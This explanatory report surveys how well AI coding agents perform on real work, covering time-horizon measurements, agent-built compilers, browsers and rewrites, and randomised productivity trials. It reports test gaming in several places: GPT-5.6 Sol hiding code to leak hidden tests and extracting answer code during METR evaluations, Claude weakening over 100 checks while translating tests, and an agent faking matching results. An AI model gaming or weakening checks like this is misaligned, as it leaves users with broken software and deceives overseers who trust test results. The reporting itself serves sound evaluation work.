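The bottom row is the most relevant to the production claim because it covers the systems that run finished models for OpenAI's customers. Agents completed a quarter of those tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

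OpenAI's researchers nevertheless find the agents valuable. The median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at list prices. In a company survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. These answers are compatible with a 46% success rate if failures are easy to spot and the agents work mostly without the researcher's attention. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

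Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these figures discredit the chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents are 80% reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its model Gemini Argon. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment because some failures come from ambiguous requests, impossible tasks or broken tools. Extrapolating from current models' scores on Epoch's index, he finds that METR's scale would predict task lengths 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implies.

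Part of the gap in length was expected, because METR measures how long tasks take a newcomer to the code, while OpenAI's estimates are for work inside a company whose staff already know it. Naam accepts that METR had anticipated up to a tenfold difference from this. That would leave a factor of three or four, much of which messier tasks could explain. METR has found that agents do worse on such tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole work instead of relying on an automatic score.

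The claim about growth depends on which success rate one looks at. OpenAI's four percentages are enough for a rough check, using METR's curve and treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

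By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely grew. The 80% horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it lies far below two hours, where these four numbers contain no data. The same agents can therefore show both Naam's slow growth and METR's fast growth.

The slope fell because the agents improved most on long tasks while still failing many shorter ones. Task length now predicts an agent's success less well than it did, and the type of work predicts it better. If agents nearly always failed a quarter of the tasks at every length, their overall success rate would not reach 80% even on the shortest tasks, no matter how well they did on the rest. A business deciding what it can safely delegate would learn more from OpenAI's list of task types than from any single time horizon.

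OpenAI warns that as models improve, staff may change which tasks they give them, a problem METR's data do not have. If researchers now give agents harder work than in March, the real improvement is larger than the percentages show. Google has published data for only one period, which is not enough to calculate a growth rate. Naam's comparison also relies on a predicted METR horizon, at a length where METR's earlier tasks gave unreliable readings. His figures are good evidence that current agents are far less dependable on real work than a casual reader of the chart would think, but weaker evidence of how fast their dependability is changing.

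### Passing the check without doing the task

All these measurements are accurate only if an agent that passes the tests has done the task, but an agent can also pass by gaming the tests. If the only test of the shop's refund feature is the order with the coat and the scarf, a program that returns $18 for that order and wrong amounts for every other order will pass.

METR encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tried to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained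 the expected answer. The model's measured horizon, the length of task it could complete, depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

For its regular measurements, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. This takes time and finds only the cheating that someone recognises.

How often agents cheat depends on the model, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can matter too. Mowshowitz, who tried GPT-6.2 Astra and collected other users' reactions, describes it as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. That fault is milder than stealing the answer and wouldn't show up in a count of forbidden actions, but it could still leave the shop's manager with a refund feature that passes every test and pays customers the wrong amount.

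## Whole programs built from written specifications

On 31 May 2022, Gary Marcus proposed a test of whether AI can build one large program from a description, which scores averaged over many tasks don't show. It was the fourth of five tests he had compiled with Ernest Davis for a proposed $100,000 bet against Elon Musk's prediction that AI would match human intelligence by 2029. To pass, AI has to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a natural-language specification or by interacting with a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that other experts raised the stake to $500,000 but Musk had not responded.

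### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted Marcus's bet, wagering that AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks, including the programming test, by the end of 2027. Under their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if he loses and Brundage gives $20,000 if he loses, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

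A panel of judges acceptable to both parties will decide. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. The AI can be partly tailored to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

The outcome of the bet between Marcus and Brundage will be weak evidence about AI's programming ability. Three of the tasks require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, and Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of these, even if it does the other seven. Marcus could therefore be wrong about code and still win. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

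Forecasters were much more confident about the programming test on its own. In October 2024, Metaculus users gave AI a 90% chance of passing it before 2030. By September 2025, the forecast was 95%, with 237 forecasters, according to the list of related questions beside LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write* (2023).

Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* stood at only 80% in July 2025, although it has the same deadline as the Metaculus question and easier terms. Its author considers "bug-free" untestable and will accept a program with no more bugs than a human's version. He also drops the ban on gluing libraries together and doesn't require the AI to write highly specialised programs such as an efficient optimising compiler. An easier condition can't be less likely than a harder one, so either one of the crowds was wrong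 or the Metaculus users also read "bug-free" loosely.

All these forecasts are more than a year old, and AI companies have since published several programs far longer than 10,000 lines.

### A compiler with an existing compiler as its answer key

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write one for the language C. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a short specification. Carlini wanted an optimising compiler, written from scratch with no dependencies, that could compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), support several kinds of processor and be compatible with GCC, an established compiler. The GCC requirement is brief but refers to everything GCC does.

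The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. They had no internet access and used only the standard library of the programming language Rust. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. He found good test suites for compilers, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. When the agents began breaking old features each time they added a new one, he built automatic checks to block such changes.

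The test suites were not enough for the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, GCC took over some of those files too, to narrow down the location of the bug. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

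The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But Carlini says it can't yet replace a real compiler. On one kind of processor, a start-up stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version took more than 60, so GCC has to compile that stage. The programs the compiler produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs often broke something else.

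Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the published code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and called it a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests, and concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite. Its list of reported bugs appeared to confirm this. He also saw nothing new in it, and thought Claude had effectively translated large parts of the compilers GCC and LLVM from its training data.

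### A browser built from published standards

In January 2026, the coding start-up Cursor announced that its agents had built a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. He says the models processed trillions of tokens of text across the company's experiments, but doesn't give a price.

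The goal was short, but browsers are well specified. Lin put the published standards for web pages into the project's files, and the agents' code comments refer to them. The agents also compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. Lin told the independent researcher Simon Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, and that people could stop a run but not steer the agents during it (highlights in Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

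A programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the published code and got 34 errors. None of the last 100 versions compiled cleanly either (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). This is partly because Lin let the agents introduce small errors, since requiring every version to compile would have slowed them all down.

The criticism of the code as published was fair, but the browser could work. Three days later, Cursor had added build instructions, and Willison got the browser running (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). It displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign floating near one of them.

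The instruction to build "from scratch" was ambiguous, and Lin said he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. For part of the page layout, the agents adapted an existing library called Taffy. One agent also imported a ready-made engine for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, instead of waiting for the agents that were writing one. JavaScript didn't run in Lin's demonstration because an agent had switched it off until the engine was ready.

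Lin never intended the browser for production. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, said he would not delete Chrome for it, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

The critic, embedding-shapes, then worked with a single agent to write a rival browser in three days. It has 20,000 lines of code and displays web pages without any outside Rust libraries (Willison, 2026, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*). Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines by then, 80 times as many. The two browsers may not handle the same range of pages, but the comparison suggests that lines of code are a poor measure of what an AI has achieved.

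### A product with no hand-written code

OpenAI's example is closer to ordinary business software, because the team had no existing program to copy. In late August 2025, three engineers started a new product and agreed to write none of the code themselves. Five months later, OpenAI's agent Codex had produced about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and hundreds of people at the company had used the product. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, estimates that building the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though the team had no hand-written version to compare it with.

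The engineers, eventually seven of them, didn't write a complete specification at the start. They broke goals into small pieces, described each piece to Codex, and turned users' complaints into requirements for the next version. They also moved design decisions from chat threads into the project's files so that Codex could read and follow them.

Codex wrote the tests too. It could start the product, record a video of a bug, fix it and record a second video showing that the fix worked. Other agents did most of the reviewing, and a change could be merged without a person reading it. This process let in poor code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning it up because Codex would otherwise imitate it. They later wrote their preferences into automatic checks and had agents do the cleanup.

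Lopopolo doesn't name the product or publish its code, so outsiders can't look for bugs as they did with the compiler and the browser. *Harness Engineering*, a similarly titled commentary on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, accepts that the product is real. It argues that systems of rules and checks can replace only some of a developer's experience, and should direct people's attention to where it matters most. Lopopolo warns that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment, and that nobody yet knows how coherent the design will remain over the years.

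### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

The best-documented case from later in 2026 is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig to Rust. People download Bun over 22 million times a month. It consisted largely of 535,496 lines of Zig, and had crashes and memory leaks of kinds that Rust can often prevent. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude do it in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a model the company had not yet released.

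Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for errors in it. These reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. In one case, they found that code that compiled and looked plausible would free the same memory twice.

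The agents translated all the code in about two days, but none of it worked. They needed roughly 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and then worked through the failing tests. Sumner monitored them throughout. When something went wrong, he changed the process that had produced the code and let Claude make the repair. The work would have cost an outside customer about $165,000 (Willison, 2026).

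Sumner's written guide was only a small part of the specification. The agents could consult the old code to see what any piece of Bun should do. They could also run the old tests, which contain a million individual checks. The tests did not need translating because they were written in a third language, TypeScript.

### What the tests missed at Anthropic

A new program can pass nearly all of a large test suite and still behave differently from the program it is meant to replace. Anthropic found this when it moved its Messages API, which customers' software uses to reach Claude, from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, according to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026). *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026), an article on iXBT, reports that in April the new system passed about 98% of the tests but matched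 the old one's results on only about a quarter of real requests. It also reports that Claude had weakened more than 100 checks while translating the tests.

Anthropic explains that users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers, so the engineers sent real requests to the old and new systems and compared the results at every stage. Agents repaired the differences, and engineers reviewed each repair. They rejected one in which an agent had made the results match by copying a missing description into the files. Public traffic moved to the new system in September, about five months after the April comparison. The new system needs about 70% less processor time than the old one.

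The old system made this possible because it could supply a correct answer for any request. Many of the year's large projects have the same advantage. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes one at GitHub that produced 800,000 lines of code.

A program can also match an old one and still be wrong. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight scientific projects. In one, a rewritten genetics tool agreed with the original on over 99.8% of a sample of 10,000 readings, but across all eight, agents could not reliably judge whether their results made scientific sense. An online shop adding partial refunds for the first time has no old version to compare with, and if its old program calculated other refunds wrongly, a faithful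 copy would repeat the errors.

### How the four cases compare with Marcus's wording

All four programs are far longer than 10,000 lines, but none clearly meets the rest of the criterion:

| Program | Natural-language specification? | More than glued libraries? | Bug-free? | Non-expert user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Yes, but GCC supplied many of the answers | Yes, though it calls GCC for one stage | No | No |
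| Cursor's browser | Yes, including detailed web standards | Mostly; it borrowed some parts | No | No |
| OpenAI's product | Yes, over five months of instructions | Probably; agents rewrote some library functions | No; Lopopolo says that it breaks and gets fixed | No |
| Bun in Rust | No; mainly the old code and tests | Yes, though Bun embeds several large libraries | Not shown | No |

The last column doesn't rule anything out, because Marcus allows either a written specification or a non-expert user. That column matters more for the production claim, since the manager who wants partial refunds is not a programmer.

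There is little evidence on such users. Repocharts' *A Mechanical Engineer Quit Big Tech to Build With AI Agents* (2026) describes a hardware designer who built an engineering calculator of more than 300,000 lines in five months. He worked 100-hour weeks and had to correct the agents constantly on the parts that were new. He had already written small calculation programs for years, so he was not a complete beginner.

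The consultancy Thoughtworks reports that an agent built a business platform of tens of thousands of lines of code from chat messages, such as a request to let customers complete a transaction without logging in. Thoughtworks' *From specification to production* calls the result production-grade. But one quoted message was a request for a way to reset the data between demonstrations, which suggests that the platform was not yet serving real customers at that stage.

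Established software doesn't meet the "bug-free" standard either. Sumner lists 13 crashes, leaks and other memory errors as a small sample of the faults fixed in one release of the old Bun. Longer programs are much less likely to meet the standard. If each line independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a bug, a program of 10,000 lines would have a 37% chance of being bug-free, and one of 100,000 lines would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Manifold's comparison with a human's version is a more useful test, but nobody has run it on these four programs.

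### Why one success can't show reliability

"Reliably" refers to a success rate, which takes many attempts to measure. Even a system that succeeds at one project in ten will sometimes succeed on its first. A system with a 90% success rate has a 5.2% chance of succeeding at 28 projects in a row and a 4.7% chance of succeeding at 29. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that a system succeeds more than 90% of the time would therefore take at least 29 different projects, all successful. At the compiler's price, 29 projects would cost about $580,000. Someone would also have to choose the projects in advance and count every failure.

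People who build large programs seldom work this way. Lin chose a browser partly because it is well specified and anyone can see whether it works. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same compiler project, and reports that Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real project. It is unusual for a developer to describe such failures. The companies behind all four cases sell AI models or coding tools, and they have little reason to publish failed projects.

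The compiler shows that in early 2026 AI agents could write a program that builds Linux, however many earlier attempts failed. But readers can't tell from the handful of reports how often such projects succeed, because they would see much the same reports whether half succeeded or one in a hundred.

Researchers can measure the success rate by choosing a list of projects beforehand. *ProgramBench* (2026) uses 200 existing programs, ranging from compression tools to language interpreters. A model receives each program's documentation and a working copy without the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way, using any language and design. But the model can run the original to check the correct behavior, which is impossible for software that doesn't exist yet.

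## Controlled experiments with working programmers

OpenAI's engineers could only estimate how much time their agents had saved. Researchers can measure the saving by randomly assigning who may use AI, or on which tasks. Estimates from such randomised trials range from 56% less time per task with AI to 19% more.

### Trials of code completion, 2022 to 2024

The best-known estimate, from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), is that programmers finished a task in 55.8% less time with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type. The 95% interval runs from 21% to 89%. In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelancers to write a toy web server in JavaScript as fast as possible, and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. The server did not have to handle real network traffic, and participants could see all twelve tests. They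 earned $160 if they finished within half an hour but only $20 if they took more than two and a half hours. In each group 35 people finished, in an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without.

Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The task also suited Copilot because it was a common exercise with a complete set of tests. Yet according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, this one exercise produced the most repeated productivity number in the literature. Other small exercises also showed large gains. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants solved algorithmic problems in Python 42.3% faster with Copilot.

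*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials of developers doing their ordinary work at three companies. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of its developers earlier access to Copilot, and the researchers counted the pull requests developers completed each week.

| Company | Period | Developers | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error (points) |
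|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | – | – | +26.1% | 10.3 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the combined gain could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. That range is wide for a study of about five thousand people, partly because most developers completed no pull requests in most weeks and many ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February raised this to 42.5%, and in April the company ended the trial early because the control group wanted Copilot too.

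The percentages are therefore estimates for the developers who adopted Copilot. If 40% of a group adopts a tool and the whole group produces 10% more, the adopters must have produced 25% more, assuming that being offered the tool had no effect on those who didn't adopt it. Dividing by 0.4 enlarges the random error as well as the effect.

Accenture also ran an earlier or parallel trial, which it abandoned when a layoff affected 42% of the participants. That trial showed an estimated fall of 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

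*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google in the summer of 2024 that used a more realistic task than the toy server. The researchers asked 96 engineers to add a logging service to ten files of unfamiliar C++ code. Those with Google's own AI features averaged 96 minutes, and the others averaged 114. After adjusting for seniority and coding habits, they estimated that the AI features cut the time by 21%. The confidence interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result could still be chance.

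The Google and Copilot field results are closer than they appear. A developer who completes 26% more pull requests in the same hours spends 21% less time on each (1/1.26 ≈ 0.79), which matches the Google result if the pull requests have not become smaller.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, tested programmers who already knew their code very well, a group AI might help less. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do anyway.

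Each developer listed real bugs and features, splitting anything that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Developers defined the tasks before the flip, so AI could not change what counted as one task, as it might when researchers count pull requests. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own hours, and METR checked many of these against screen recordings.

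Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

The researchers then examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it didn't help.
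- They already knew the code. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project does things.

Becker and colleagues leave unresolved whether the developers slowed down because they were bad at using Cursor, which only 44% of them had tried before. Those who had used it slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. With only 16 developers, however, any comparison between subgroups is weak, and the researchers call this part of their analysis speculative.

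### Why slower work felt faster

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), but they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

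The programmers in METR's study may have mistaken less effort for less time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of 1,237 people doing simple mental tasks, participants expected AI to save time, but those who used it took as long as those who did not, though they reported less effort. Participants showed no such bias when they imagined help from another person. In a related study, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who had just used AI believed more strongly in the time saving and were more likely to use AI again. None of these tasks was programming, so this is only a plausible explanation for METR's result.

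Programmers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. Participants in Peng and colleagues' study guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured effect. A company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them therefore can't correct their answers simply by lowering them.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

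METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of the rest, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do by hand. One described avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. With AI, six of them take four and a half hours each and the other four take one hour each.

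| Tasks the developer submits | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 31 | 22.5% less time |
| Seven, leaving out three of the four that AI speeds up | 28 | 28 | None |
| Six, leaving out all four | 24 | 27 | 12.5% more time |

The coin flip can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits. The comparison is fair for those tasks but wrong for the developer's work as a whole.

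After the flip, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, work by hand would look faster than it was, which would again hide the benefit of AI. Developers running agents often did something unrelated while they waited, and had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Their estimates could be too high or too low, depending on whether they counted the waiting.

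METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much. The refusals don't show how much either, since a developer who turns down $50 an hour may be avoiding tedium as much as lost time.

Researchers can prevent this selection by setting the tasks themselves. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a company's robot programmers set aside two days for prepared tasks. On the first day, one group worked by hand in the morning and with an agent in the afternoon, while the other did the reverse. Nobody could hold back a task, but the tasks were not the engineers' own work. METR is also considering fixed tasks and shorter, better-paid experiments.

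### Trials that test understanding

Two trials from 2026 measured whether programmers understand the code that AI helps them produce. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. It randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. Both used GPT-4.1.

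The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, and novices did as well as experts. But the students with the agent did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students had to extend their programs with only the chatbot, those who had used the agent did little better than the others, despite starting from more complete programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This comparison is weaker evidence because the quality of the first programs was not randomly assigned.

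*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar drawback for people learning something new. In this trial, run at Anthropic, 52 mostly junior engineers did two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI assistance finished slightly faster, though the difference could have been due to chance, and scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. How they used the AI seemed to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports scores of at least 65% for those who asked it conceptual questions and below 40% for those who had it write the code. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so this gap may reflect weaker engineers delegating more.

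Borg and colleagues found no such disadvantage when somebody else took over the code. In late 2024, before agents were common, they had participants add a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. They then randomly assigned the resulting code to new developers, who extended it without AI. The new developers worked about equally fast on both kinds of code, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly. This is compatible with the students' results. A newcomer has to learn the code in either case, but someone who wrote it normally has a head start, which the students with the agent seem to have lost.

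### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the main results on one scale. The field trials' figure is converted from pull requests per week.

| Participants and code | Tools | Change in time per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 freelancers, new toy program | Copilot, 2022 | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| About 5,000 company developers, own work | Copilot, 2022–23 | −21% | −32% to −6% |
| 96 Google engineers, unfamiliar code | Google's AI features, 2024 | −21% | −40% to +3% |
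| 16 open-source developers, own projects | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, own projects | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 other open-source developers, own projects | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Task length explains little of the difference between the studies' results. Without AI, the toy server took 161 minutes and Google's task took 114, while METR's tasks averaged about two hours. The amount of existing code varied far more, from almost none to over a million lines.

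Familiarity with the work probably matters too. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed people most on the work they knew best. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, but that difference could easily be chance. The developers in the company trials were also doing their normal work, though, and they appeared to gain even with a weaker tool than METR's participants had.

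Part of that conflict may come from what the researchers counted. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour that a task was forecast to take. Since they also took 19% longer, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. Counting lines would therefore have shown a gain even though tasks took longer. Pull requests are harder to inflate because colleagues review them, but developers can still split their work into smaller ones. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, developers compiled their code far more often and compilation failed more often, which could mean more trial and error. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 measures of productivity in such research, of which a typical study uses five.

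METR's two trials are the best evidence on newer tools because they used largely the same method and ten developers took part in both. The 16 developers in the first trial took 19% longer with AI, while the ten who returned for the second took 18% less time with it. Those ten may already have differed from the other six, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. But the missing tasks probably make the improvement look smaller than it was, so better tools are still the most likely reason for much of the change.

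### Effects beyond the individual

Because these trials are randomised, they are good evidence that AI caused a difference in the tasks measured, but they are much less informative about a whole company. If developers with AI send more changes to colleagues without it, those colleagues spend more time reviewing and less on their own work. This widens the gap between the groups even if the company produces no more than before. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses company and public records to estimate that large gains on individual tasks have only partly reached released software.

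AI laboratories also replace their models faster than researchers can run and publish trials. In May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) still described the existing productivity studies as tests of code completion and chat. METR's second trial did include agents, but its results date from February 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its most enthusiastic AI users had also already stopped taking part.

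## How much production code AI writes, and what follows

Records of the code itself are months newer than any published trial and cover far more programmers. By autumn 2026, AI was writing at least three quarters of new code at two companies that develop AI. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, AI agents drafted over 40% of proposed changes. The effect on finished software seems to be much smaller.

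### Adoption

Most professional programmers now use AI. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that 90% of developers in a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, use coding agents every week. The article gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question, so the figure is a rough guide. A year earlier, 51% of professional developers surveyed by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, said they used AI tools daily, according to *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026). One survey asked about weekly use of agents and the other about daily use of any AI tool, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

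Many people who use AI still don't hand whole tasks to it. Among monthly users of GitHub Copilot, 55% use its agent features, up from 35% a year before, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's yearly report. Use varies by industry. In a sample of public projects, construction had the highest rate of agent-created pull requests, at about 9%. The rate was below 3% in health care, mining and agriculture, although more than 40% of the projects mentioned AI. The sample goes back to 2022, before coding agents were common, which lowers all these rates.

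### The share of new code at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, as Fortune (2024) reported. In April 2026, Pichai (2026) said in *Cloud Next ‘26* that 75% of all new code at Google was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. He does not say whether Google counts lines or changes, or how it treats AI code that an engineer then edits.

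AI's share of the code rose faster at Anthropic. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's code base before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus never defines a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

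Another figure in the prospectus shows why the definition matters. From July to September 2026, the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the average in 2024, when engineers wrote nearly all their code by hand. If people still wrote 10% of the code, each engineer would be writing at least 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, while also directing agents. If they wrote only as much as before, Claude's share would be about 98%. Either the true share is well above 90%, or the two figures count different things, perhaps changes and lines.

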